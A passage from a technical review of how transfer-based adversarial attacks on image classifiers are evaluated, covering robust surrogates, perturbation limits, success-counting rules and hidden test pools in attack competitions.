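- Admix blends a small share of other pictures into the image before each gradient.
- UAP looks for a single noise pattern that works on every picture.
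- GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections at each step.
- LGV goes on training the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects 40 versions of its weights to attack in turn.

The remaining four attacks query the target. Square Attack needs its scores, and SignFlip needs only its labels. BASES attacks ten standard surrogates together and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight given to each. TREMBA trains a noise generator on four standard surrogates, then queries the target to search over the generator's inputs.

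The robust ResNet-50 appears in two of the group's experiments with slightly different results, so the table lists the two results separately. The table omits SignFlip because the paper gives its exact rate only for the robust model (4.3% in the second experiment).

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50, two-model experiment | Robust ResNet-50, nine-defence experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
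| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.3% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| UAP | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

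Every transfer attack succeeds less than 3% of the time on the robust model, including LGV, which fools the standard model nine times in ten. Two entries need care because the paper gives Admix's rate on the standard model as 77.9% in one place and 99.95% in another, and LGV's rate on the robust model more than doubles between experiments. The introduction also reports that LGV's rate drops from 87.4% to 2.2%, but that compares a standard ResNet-50 with a robust ResNet-18. These issues don't affect the size of the drop.

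More computation did not help much. With four times the budget, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2% and BASES did not improve. Raising the perturbation limit to 16/255 helped more, but TI-FGSM, the best of the nine transfer attacks, reached 83.5% on the standard model and only 15.6% on the robust one, or 18.7% with five times as many steps. TREMBA, which uses queries, reached 32.7%.

These rates are so low that the robust ResNet-50 is a poor test of which attack is better. Out of 5,000 images, MI-FGSM's 1.5% is about 75 images and VMI-FGSM's 1.7% is about 83. Random resizing has the opposite problem, because nearly every attack beats it. A held-out defence is useful for ranking attacks only if their success rates against it differ by a clear margin.

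### Nine defences and the exposed mixture

Djilani and colleagues' second experiment covers nine defended models from RobustBench and adds a fourteenth attack, SGM. Three models use plain multi-step adversarial training. A small transformer, ViT-S, adds convolutional layers at its input. Four larger networks from one research group add heavy data augmentation, pre-training and weight averaging over training. The ninth is the mixture of a robust and a standard model.

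| Model | AutoAttack (full access) | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50, plain | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2, plain | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| ViT-S with convolutional input | 34.8% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, heavy augmentation | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Swin-B, heavy augmentation | 27.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
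| ConvNeXt-L, heavy augmentation | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L, heavy augmentation | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Mixture | 25.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

AutoAttack changes the mixture's prediction less often than any other model's, but the mixture is the most vulnerable of the nine models to MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM, SGM, GHOST and BASES. It does worse than the ResNet-18, the weakest model under full access, against nine of the twelve attacks that use surrogates. If the mixture were the only robust model in the held-out set, transfer attacks would look several times stronger against robust models than they are.

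Djilani and colleagues conclude that heavy data augmentation is the best defence against black-box attackers. The four models that support this also share an origin, pre-training and a larger size, so the experiment cannot show which of these factors matters. Size alone does not seem to matter, since going from Swin-B to Swin-L lowers AutoAttack's success rate only slightly and leaves that of the transfer attacks unchanged.

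### Swapping the surrogate

All of these results come from standard surrogates. In a third experiment, Djilani and colleagues used robust surrogates and kept the perturbation limit at 4/255. They replaced the standard WideResNet-101-2 in the single-surrogate attacks with a robust one, and the ensemble attacks also used a robust Swin-B. Each cell of the table gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

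| Target | MI-FGSM | GHOST | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 15.96% | 49.36% → 17.95% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98% → 12.44% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% → 8.94% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| Mixture | 2.00% → 7.59% | 1.70% → 6.69% | 4.77% → 11.77% |

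Across eleven attacks, robust surrogates lower success on the standard ResNet-50 by an average of 35 points and raise it on the four defended models by about 6.5. The GHOST result on Swin-L is the most informative because success rises fifteenfold even though the target is a transformer and the surrogate is a convolutional network from a different research group. BASES gains more points, but its robust surrogates include a Swin-B that the same group trained with the same recipe as the Swin-L, so it partly repeats the overlap that inflated scores in the competition.

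Switching from standard to robust surrogates also changes which defence looks safer. The mixture is more vulnerable than Swin-L to all eleven attacks with standard surrogates, but less vulnerable to eight of them with robust surrogates. This fits Djilani and colleagues' suspicion that the mixture's standard half is its weak point.

The ranking of attacks also changes with the surrogate. On Swin-L, leaving out UAP, TI-FGSM is the best of the eight transfer attacks with a standard surrogate (1.22%) and MI-FGSM is the worst (0.51%). With a robust surrogate, MI-FGSM reaches 8.94%, almost level with the leader, while TI-FGSM is next to last (6.78%). LGV falls from second place to last (1.57%), apparently because of its extra training. Djilani and colleagues attacked LGV's retrained copies of the robust surrogate with AutoAttack and found a robust accuracy of zero, against an average of 51.5% for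 GHOST's copies. The retraining had destroyed the robustness that made the surrogate useful, but LGV's images still fooled the standard ResNet-50 81% of the time.

To explain their results, they computed the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. Robust targets align better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. This fits the linear account of transfer.

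### Using both kinds at once

An attacker facing an unknown defence doesn't know whether to pick standard or robust surrogates, so the obvious choice is to use both. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues added a robust ResNet-50 and a robust XCiT-S12 to the four standard ResNets. They also propose the common weakness attack (CWA). Its version with momentum, MI-CWA, behaves very differently from MI-FGSM when the surrogates include robust models.

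| Target (16/255) | MI-FGSM, four standard | MI-FGSM, plus two robust | MI-CWA, four standard | MI-CWA, plus two robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 75.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 37.4% | 35.7% | 73.6% |
| Robust XCiT-M12 | 18.5% | 22.8% | 21.2% | 77.8% |
| Robust XCiT-L12 | 16.3% | 19.8% | 18.2% | 71.7% |

Adding robust surrogates to an ordinary average gains three or four points on the robust targets. The formula for averaged logits suggests why. With $p$ the probabilities that the combined logits give and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is

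$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left(\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} (p - e_y).$$

Each surrogate's influence is proportional to how strongly its logits respond to changes in the pixels. Robust training makes that response small, so two robust networks have little influence compared with four standard ones, whatever their nominal weight. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the one useful surrogate as overwhelmed by the others.

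CWA starts from an approximation of the loss. Let $p_i$ now stand for the point where the attack on model $i$ would do best, and let $H_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives there, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The expected shortfall of an image $x$ from those best points depends on $(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)$. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\big].$$

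A good image lies where the loss is flat and close to every model's own best point. To find a flat region, CWA first takes a small step in the direction that weakens the attack and computes its gradients from there. To get close to every model's best point, it takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, dividing each gradient by its length. The net movement over the round becomes one update, and MI-CWA applies momentum to it. According to the CWA paper's analysis, the successive steps favour points where the surrogates' gradients agree.

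The division by length matters here because it gives a robust surrogate as large a step as a standard one. In an ablation without outer momentum, the plain iterative attack fooled XCiT-L12 15.7% of the time, the flatness part alone 20.5%, the surrogate-by-surrogate part alone 67.1%, and both together 72.0%. Almost all the gain on robust targets comes from how CWA combines the surrogates. Giving the robust surrogates more weight in an ordinary average might achieve much of that gain.

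CWA helps little when no surrogate resembles the target. With only the four standard ResNets as surrogates, it falls behind MI-FGSM on the standard transformer ViT-B/16, 46.6% to 52.9%, the same reversal that Wang and colleagues found with other surrogates. The 71.7% on XCiT-L12 comes from an easy hold-out, because the surrogates include XCiT-S12, a smaller model from the same family trained by the same researchers. That figure measures how well the attack works when the attacker has guessed the defender's recipe.

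The perturbation limit also matters. With the same six surrogates at 4/255, MI-CWA scores 22.9% on XCiT-L12 and a version of MI-FGSM that only seeks flat regions scores 14.6%. This 8-point gain is about what Djilani and colleagues got from robust surrogates on Swin-L at the same limit.

At 16/255, SSA combined with CWA fools most of the standard targets more than 99% of the time and XCiT-L12 59.4% of the time, so the lower success rate on standard targets that comes with purely robust surrogates is avoidable.

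### How robust the surrogate has to be

Djilani and colleagues say that matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's has a large effect. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, say that a surrogate's robustness matters little. These claims concern different comparisons, so they need not conflict.

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 models on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They ranked the defended ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack and used the worst, the median and the best as surrogates, alongside eight standard models. The table shows how much the attacks raised the error rate, in percentage points. The defended models mislabelled 28.3% of images without any attack. The middle column covers the four attacks that Fenaux and colleagues single out as strongest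 against defended models (Admix, VNI-FGSM, OPS and PGN).

| Surrogate | 17 defended targets, nine attacks | 17 defended targets, four strongest attacks | 68 standard targets, nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7 | 2.3 | 33.2 |
| Least robust of the defended models | 3.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Median | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Most robust | 4.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The large step is from no robustness to some, which Djilani and colleagues measured. On defended targets, the four strongest attacks gain about two points between the least robust model and the median, and there is nothing more to gain beyond the median. The degree of robustness therefore seems to matter a little at the low end, but with only one model at each level, the difference could also come from architecture.

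The claim that the degree of robustness doesn't matter rests on a separate test with CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues split the defended models into ten groups by robustness, drew one surrogate at random from each, and correlated the surrogates' robustness with how well attacks transferred from them to the other defended models. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten points, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The test rules out a tight relationship but not a moderate one. Neither group tested surrogates with only slight robust training on ImageNet, so we don't know how much is needed for the benefit to begin.

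A mid-ranked robust surrogate is fairly clearly good enough for an evaluator, who has little reason to look for the best one on the leaderboard. Leaving out robust surrogates has a much larger effect than choosing a mid-ranked one, and it also changes the ranking of the attacks. Against the defended ImageNet models, OPS is the best of the nine attacks from standard surrogates and VNI-FGSM is fifth. From the median robust surrogate, VNI-FGSM is first and OPS is fourth. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that, for an attacker free to choose the attack, using only standard surrogates understates the damage to defended ImageNet models by a factor of about 2.2.

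They also ask what an attacker should do without knowing whether the target is defended, and treat the question as a game in which each side chooses between defended and standard models. In the ImageNet version where the attacker also picks the attack, the attacker's best strategy is to run VNI-FGSM from a defended surrogate 96% of the time and OPS from standard surrogates otherwise. The defender should deploy a defended model 88% of the time. This result assumes that every image is under attack and ignores the accuracy a defended model loses on ordinary images, so real defenders may well choose standard models more often. Still, an attack paper that claims strength against unknown defences but uses only standard surrogates follows nearly the reverse of the attacker's best strategy.

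### What a failed transfer shows

Suppose an attack fools a defence 1% of the time. Write $v(f)$ for the share of pictures on which some change within the limit would fool the defence $f$. Every attack $a$ then satisfies

$$s(a,f) \le v(f),$$

because an attack cannot succeed on a picture where no allowed change works. A high success rate proves that the defence is weak. A low one proves almost nothing, since $v(f)$ may be anywhere above it.

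The transfer attack LGV changes 2.9% of the robust ResNet-50's predictions and AutoAttack changes 43.8%, so LGV succeeds on about one vulnerable image in fifteen. On Swin-L the figures are 1.0% and 26.0%. Both models are more robust than a standard network, but the transfer results don't show how much more. AutoAttack's figures are only lower bounds on $v(f)$.

Under the linear approximation, a transfer can fail because the target's gradients are small or because the surrogate's gradients point in a different direction. A better surrogate fixes only the second problem. In the swap experiment on Swin-L, GHOST's success rate rises from 0.5% to 8.2%, nearly a third of AutoAttack's, and BASES's rises to 12.6%, nearly half of AutoAttack's, so much of the original failure came from the surrogate.

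HGD also did much worse in a different test. The MI-FGSM attack that won the 2017 competition fooled it 13.6% of the time, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples made on four ordinary ResNets fooled a version of it 75.4% of the time. Those tests used a higher perturbation limit than the competition's average and differed in other ways, but 13.6% would still have been a badly misleading measure of HGD's robustness.

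Djilani and colleagues make a weaker and more plausible claim in the other direction, that robustness under full access predicts robustness against attackers without it. As a rough check on their nine models, the rank correlation between AutoAttack's success and MI-FGSM's is 0.86 for the eight models other than the mixture, but 0.30 with the mixture included (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated).

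Even the 0.86 comes mostly from differences between families. The three plain models are all more exposed than the four with heavy augmentation, and within each family the order under AutoAttack is a poor guide to the order under transfer. The eight models come from three sources, so they provide about three independent comparisons and one clear exception.

The prediction works better when the attacker has a suitable surrogate or can query the target. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM's success rate on the four defended targets is 12.4% on ResNet-18, 9.7% on ConvNeXt-L, 8.9% on Swin-L and 7.6% on the mixture. This matches AutoAttack's order, ignoring the near-tie between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The relative gaps are smaller, though, with MI-FGSM succeeding only 1.4 times as often on ResNet-18 as on Swin-L, while AutoAttack succeeds twice as often. Square Attack, which queries the target, has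 a success rate between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's on all seven models for which the paper lists it. Some of this agreement is expected because Square Attack is one of AutoAttack's four component attacks.

AutoAttack's ranking is a sensible first guess at how defences of the same type will compare against a well-equipped attacker. It doesn't measure how a defence will perform against adversarial images made with standard surrogates, which is the test used in most attack papers.

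### Composing the set

To support a claim about defences in general, the held-out set needs several models with multi-step adversarial training, from at least two research groups, because that family is the hardest to fool and is missing from the inherited set. It should also include a mixture, which responds to surrogates differently from any of its components. Input-cleaning defences such as HGD can stay if the classifier behind the cleaning step is neither a surrogate nor closely related to one. Results should be reported separately for each family, because an average over HGD at 95% and XCiT-L12 at 26% would hide the difference between them.

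Each attack should also run twice against the robust models, once with standard surrogates only and once with a set that includes robust ones. The robust surrogates should come from a different source than the held-out models, which rules out pairs such as XCiT-S12 and XCiT-L12. If an attack beats the others only when it uses standard surrogates, the paper has shown an advantage only for attackers who have not guessed that the target has a defence.

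AutoAttack's success rate on each held-out model is worth reporting beside the transfer results wherever AutoAttack is valid. It shows whether a transfer rate of 3% comes from a model that even an attacker with the weights could rarely fool or from one that such an attacker could fool 44% of the time. RobustBench publishes the matching robust accuracy for the models it lists, so the extra column needs no new attack runs for them. Randomised defences and diffusion purification have no such entry, and a low transfer rate on them should be read only as a result about the attack.

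## Setting the perturbation limit and counting successes

Published success rates for MI-FGSM against an adversarially trained model include 1.68% and 10.52%, reported by Djilani and colleagues, and 40.6%, reported by Wang and colleagues. All three attacks took ten steps on a standard residual network. The perturbation limit and the rule for what counts as a success explain most of the difference, and the counting rule explains more of it.

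### Which limit

Most transfer papers use 16/255 and RobustBench uses 4/255, with Li and colleagues' 8/255 and the 2017 competition's mixture of limits in between.

The main argument for 4/255 is that defenders train for it. In multi-step adversarial training, the defender picks a limit and trains the model to keep the same label for perturbations within that limit. On ImageNet the limit is usually the leaderboard's 4/255, so an attack that succeeds only at 16/255 exceeds what the defender trained for. Djilani and colleagues also argue that wide limits have shaped the theory of transfer. They list ten explanations of why adversarial images transfer, with the experiment behind each. Only two of those experiments used a limit they consider strict enough, and neither used ImageNet.

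The main argument for 16/255 is that a real attacker has no reason to respect the defender's training limit. A transfer attacker also gets no feedback from the target, so at 4/255 there may be too few successes to measure. On the robust ResNet-50, the nine transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues ran succeed 1.0% to 2.5% of the time at 4/255, and 9.9% to 15.6% of the time at 16/255. On standard models, however, 16/255 leaves little room to tell attacks apart. Six of the nine fool the standard ResNet-50 at least 94% of the time at that limit.

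Visibility to people is a limited guide to setting the perturbation limit. A change of 4/255 is 1.6% of the colour range and is hard to see at normal size. A change of 16/255 is 6.3% and often shows as a grainy texture on even areas such as sky or skin. Visibility matters if a person will check the picture, but hardly at all if only an automatic filter will. The limit is also a crude measure of visibility, because it treats noise in foliage and noise on a blank wall alike. Hiding the noise better can lower the attack's success rate. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model to keep its changes inconspicuous, fools VGG-16 51.3% of the time, while LTP, a trained generator without that aim, reaches 99.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's lower success to its priority on staying unnoticed.

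The limit can also change which defence looks safest. These are MI-FGSM's success rates in the tests by Djilani and colleagues:

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 57.77% | 77.33% | 88.79% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 4.08% | 12.40% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1.68% | 3.56% | 11.24% |
| Mixture of a robust and a standard model | 2.03% | 3.46% | 6.23% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.56% | 1.25% | 3.43% |

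Of the nine defended models, the mixture is the most vulnerable to transfer at 4/255, the fourth most at 8/255 and the fifth most at 16/255, where the small ResNet-18 is twice as vulnerable. Djilani and colleagues write that their trends stay the same at larger limits, which holds for most of the models but not for the mixture. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between MI-FGSM's success and AutoAttack's success at 4/255 is 0.30 when MI-FGSM is run at 4/255 and 0.73 when it is run at 16/255. The mixture's odd behaviour under transfer is therefore largely limited to small perturbations.

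Averaging over several limits, as the 2017 competition did, stops an attacker from specialising in one of them, but the limits contribute unequally. Across the three limits that Djilani's group measured, the largest, 16/255, contributes about two thirds of the total on the robust ResNet-50 and 40% on the standard one. An averaged score against a robust model therefore mostly reflects results at that limit. Reporting each limit separately avoids this problem and needs no extra runs.

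### Four ways to count a success

Let $x$ be the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $a(x)$ the altered picture, $f$ the target model and $t$ the wrong label that a targeted attack aims for. The last column gives an invented example in which a robust model labels 62 of 100 original pictures correctly. The attack makes the model mislabel 7 of those 62. Of the other 38, 1 becomes correctly labelled and 5 change from one wrong label to another.

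| What counts as a success | Formula | Score of an attack that changes nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | $\Pr[f(a(x)) \neq y]$ | The model's ordinary error rate | 44% |
| A changed prediction | $\Pr[f(a(x)) \neq f(x)]$ | 0% | 13% |
| An error on a picture the model first got right | $\Pr[f(a(x)) \neq y \mid f(x) = y]$ | 0% | 11.3% |
| The chosen wrong label | $\Pr[f(a(x)) = t]$ | Almost 0% | Depends on $t$ |

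Write $c$ for the model's error rate on unaltered pictures. Let $b$, $r$ and $m$ be the shares of all pictures that the attack breaks, repairs and moves between wrong labels. The first three counts are then

$$s_{\text{wrong}} = c + b - r, \qquad s_{\text{changed}} = b + r + m, \qquad s_{\text{broken}} = \frac{b}{1-c}.$$

Fenaux and colleagues use a variant, the rise in the error rate, which equals $b - r$ and is 6 points in the example.

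Counting any wrong label makes sense for someone choosing a defence, because one minus this rate is the accuracy users get under attack, and ordinary mistakes affect them too. It is misleading for judging an attack, because the attack gets credit for $c$. This hardly mattered in the 2017 competition, because the images were so easy that the ensemble-trained baseline mislabelled only 2.1% of them before any alteration in the first round. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the same count can now include a large error that the attack did not cause.

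Counting changed predictions gives an attack no credit for errors the defence already made on the clean images, but it counts a change from a wrong label to the correct one as a success. It also fails for randomised defences, whose predictions can change between two runs on the same unaltered image.

Counting errors only on pictures the model classified correctly before the attack is the best measure of what the attack adds. However, each model is then tested on a different set of pictures, and a weak model may be attacked only on the easy ones. Testing every model on the pictures they all classify correctly solves this, but that set is easier than real traffic.

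Counting how often an attack produces a chosen wrong label needs almost no correction for the model's ordinary mistakes, since these rarely land on one particular label out of 999. But attacks succeed so rarely by this measure that it often cannot rank them. Of the 25 targeted entries that Wang and colleagues list, 24 hit the chosen label on the adversarially trained model between 0.0% and 0.3% of the time. The exception, OPS, scores 45.2% on that model and only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. This may be because OPS draws features of the chosen category that a robust model recognises.

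### Why MI-FGSM scores 1.68%, 10.52% and 40.6%

In a test of nine defended models, Djilani and colleagues measured a success rate of 1.68% at a limit of 4/255 and 11.24% at 16/255. Their separate study of step counts started from 10.52%, with ten steps at 16/255, and the matching figure at 4/255 is 1.53%. In both comparisons, quadrupling the limit multiplied the success rate by about seven. In the step-count study, increasing the number of steps to 20 raised the rate at 16/255 to 11.61%, and 50 steps raised it to 12.67%.

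Changing the limit also changed how many steps the attack needed to reach the edge of the allowed range. The step size stayed at 2/255, so the attack needed at least two steps at the smaller limit and eight at the larger one.

Next comes the count. Djilani and colleagues define success as a changed prediction over all pictures, but their numbers fit a count over the pictures that the model first got right. On those pictures a changed prediction and a wrong label are the same thing. Two details point this way:

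- MI-FGSM gave the same result in all three repeat runs. With 5,000 pictures in the denominator, each picture is worth 0.02 points, so every rate would end in an even digit. Five of the nine rates do not: 0.89%, 0.63%, 0.37%, 0.49% and 2.03%.
- The robust ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 25.32%, and AutoAttack's success rate on it is 50.53%. If that rate covered all pictures, the model's ordinary accuracy would be the sum, 75.9%. A standard ResNet-18 reaches only about 70%. If the rate covers only pictures the model got right, its ordinary accuracy is $25.32 / (1 - 0.5053)$, or 51.2%, which is believable for a small robust model.

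The same calculation for the robust ResNet-50 gives an ordinary accuracy of about 62%, so the model mislabels about 38% of pictures before any attack. The 1.53% rate therefore represents about 48 pictures, not the 77 or so it would if it were calculated over all 5,000.

This makes it possible to convert the result at 16/255 into the count that Wang and colleagues use, any wrong label. If the attack repairs none of the model's existing errors, the converted rate is

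$$0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.1052 \approx 0.44 .$$

| Step | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, pictures it first got right | 1.5% | |
| Same attack and model at 16/255 | 10.5% | +9 |
| Same runs, any wrong label | about 44% | about +34 |
| Wang's benchmark: 16/255, any wrong label, other surrogate, target and pictures | 40.6% | about −4 |

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the counting rule changes first, it adds about 37 points, and changing the perturbation limit then adds less than 6. The counting rule accounts for the largest part in either order.

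The last step changes the surrogate, the target model and the pictures together, and the published figures do not cleanly separate their effects. The surrogate's effect is probably small, because both surrogates are standard 50-layer residual networks. When Djilani's group replaced their standard WideResNet-50-2 with a deeper standard network, MI-FGSM's success rate at 4/255 moved by at most 0.3 points on each of the four defended models they tested with both surrogates.

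### The adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark

The glossary in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues defines a benign sample as one that the network classifies correctly. The results for the adversarially trained model suggest that it misclassified some test pictures before they were perturbed, so counting every wrong label as a successful attack could overstate the success rate.

Of the 27 gradient-based attacks, 21 score between 39.7% and 43.6% against the adversarially trained model. The median is 41.2%. On VGG-16, the same attacks score between 36.5% and 95.3%. The weakest, I-FGSM, appears to fool the adversarially trained model more often (39.7%) than the undefended VGG-16 (36.5%), probably because the adversarially trained model misclassifies well over a third of the images without any attack.

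The benchmark paper does not give the model's error rate on unaltered images, $c$, but its tables suggest an upper limit. If an attack causes at least as many errors as it corrects, its published rate $s_{\text{wrong}}$ cannot be below $c$. The lowest rate of any untargeted attack against this model is 38.4%, for the ADA generator, so $c$ is probably no higher than that. It could be lower, since even weak attacks may add a few percentage points. The table corrects the published rates under two assumed values of $c$, using $(s_{\text{wrong}} - c)/(1 - c)$ and assuming that attacks correct no errors.

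| Attack | Published rate | Corrected, $c$ = 38.4% | Corrected, $c$ = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 14.9% | 19.4% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.5% | 39.8% |
| MI-FGSM, surrogate retrained with DRA | 70.8% | 52.6% | 55.1% |

The corrected success rates of weak attacks depend heavily on the assumed $c$, so MI-FGSM's 3.6% is an estimate rather than a measurement. The rates of strong attacks are less sensitive to $c$, and the correction increases their advantage over weak attacks. OPS is 1.5 times as successful as MI-FGSM on the published rates, and between about five and ten times as successful after correction.

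The correction treats every attack alike, so it keeps the order of attacks on any one model but changes the comparison between defences. On the published rates, MEF does worst against randomised smoothing (41.2%) and better against the adversarially trained model (47.6%). The lowest success rates against randomised smoothing suggest that it mislabels up to about 26% of the unaltered pictures, which brings MEF's corrected rate there to about 20%. The adversarially trained model then becomes the hardest target in the pool for MEF, at 15% to 19%, although it looked average when any wrong label counted as a success.

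Counting ordinary errors as successful attacks also inflates each attack's mean over the five defences. If the ordinary error is 38% for adversarial training and 26% for randomised smoothing, those two models add about 13 points to every mean. MI-FGSM's mean is 31.5%, so up to two fifths of it may be errors the models would make without an attack.

### Pictures, resizing and file formats

Wang and colleagues use 1,000 public competition images, so each percentage point of success rate is ten images, and VMI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained model is 13 images. Testing both attacks on the same images makes small gaps somewhat more reliable than testing them on independent samples would, but a gap this small still needs an error bar.

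The pictures also affect $c$. The competition pictures are easy, so a model should make fewer ordinary mistakes on them than on ImageNet's validation set. Validation error rates, such as the 38% for Djilani's robust ResNet-50, therefore cannot simply stand in for the missing figure in Wang's benchmark.

Resizing may have the opposite effect. The public pictures are 299 by 299 pixels, and Wang and colleagues shrink them to 224 by 224. Inception v3 normally takes the larger size, so it may make more mistakes on the smaller pictures. If an evaluator adds the noise before shrinking the picture, the shrinking also blends neighbouring pixels and weakens fine noise. Papers that use the same 1,000 pictures may therefore run different tests.

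As a last step before testing, Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered pictures as PNG or JPG files. Many researchers instead pass them to the target as fractional numbers, which ordinary image files cannot store. Rounding to whole colour values moves each value by at most half a unit, which is about 3% of a limit of 16/255 and 12.5% of a limit of 4/255, so it matters more under the stricter limit. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly. JPG compression changes them again, which can remove some of the noise or push a value past the limit, so researchers who use JPG should check the limit on the saved file.

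### A minimal reporting standard

A paper needs few extra runs to make its success rates comparable with other people's:

- **Limits.** Run 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, report them separately, and name the limit for which the defender trained each model.
- **An attack that changes nothing.** Put the unaltered pictures through the same resizing, saving and classification as the altered ones, and print the error rate as the first row of the table.
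- **The count.** Lead with errors on pictures the model first got right, and state how many pictures that is for each model. Give the rate of any wrong label beside it for readers who are choosing a defence.
- **The attack's settings.** Name the surrogate's exact weights, the number and size of the steps, the source and size of the pictures, and the file format.
- **The labels.** Publish three labels for each picture and model: the correct one, the prediction on the unaltered picture and the prediction on the altered one.

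The published labels matter most, because anyone can compute every untargeted count from them, including counts the original paper did not use. For 5,000 pictures and nine defended models, the labels for each attack and limit fit in a small file of 45,000 rows.

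## Building a hidden test pool and combining its scores

Published labels let anyone recount an attack's successes, but the count is still inflated if the inventor tuned the attack against the defences used in the test. An organiser can prevent this by keeping those defences hidden from the inventor. To do so, the organiser must decide, roughly in this order, who supplies the defences, how to treat near-copies, what entrants learn between rounds, whether attacks may query the target, and which score ranks them.

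Four competitions after 2017 made these decisions in different ways.

| Competition | Who supplied the targets | What entrants could not see | Access to the target | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAD 2018 | Entrants | Rivals' entries | None | Transfer at 32/255 to defences often built from published parts |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Entrants | Rivals' models and the test pictures | 1,000 queries per picture, label only | Attackers who can query, on small pictures in 200 categories |
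| Defence-model competition, 2021 | Organisers | The 15 models of the second stage | Full, while the attack runs | Short full-access attacks on adversarially trained models, mostly for CIFAR-10 |
| Unrestricted ImageNet competition, 2021 | Organisers | The three target models and the final pictures | Scores for submitted pictures | Visible changes to pictures, against large standard classifiers |

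### Who supplies the defences

When entrants supply the defences, the pool includes ideas the organisers would not have thought of, but also public models that entrants found convenient to download. CAAD 2018 repeated the 2017 contest with nearly the same rules. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), whose team won both attack tracks, describe it in *CAAD 2018*. The 2017 rules required teams to publish their code, so everyone in 2018 started from the same attacks, defences and networks. The 2018 defences were hidden, but Sharma's team guessed which networks defenders would use and chose its surrogates for the targeted track accordingly. It dropped the standard Inception v3 from the 2017 winner's ensemble and attacked all five publicly released adversarially trained networks instead.

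The perturbation limit was now 32/255, which entrants knew in advance, and programs had one second per picture instead of five, on a faster graphics card. In a development round, Sharma's team entered MI-FGSM, the 2017 winning attack, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, and came seventh. It then switched to a network trained beforehand to turn a picture into an adversarial one in a single pass, the approach that had come fourth in 2017, and doubled its noise from 16/255 to 32/255. In the team's own tests on the 1,000 development pictures, this attack fooled the 2017 winning defence 100% of the time, against 69.9% for the shortened MI-FGSM. A hidden pool's ranking of attacks therefore applies only under that pool's time and perturbation limits.

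Organisers who choose the targets themselves can exclude weak or broken entries, but the pool then reflects their idea of a defence. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, used only adversarially trained models, on the grounds that these were the best defences available, their predictions contain no randomness, and their gradients exist. Those are good reasons for a test of full-access attacks, but the choice means that the result gives no information about purification, smoothing or randomised defences. Of the 15 models in each stage, 13 were for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, so ImageNet supplied 13% of the score.

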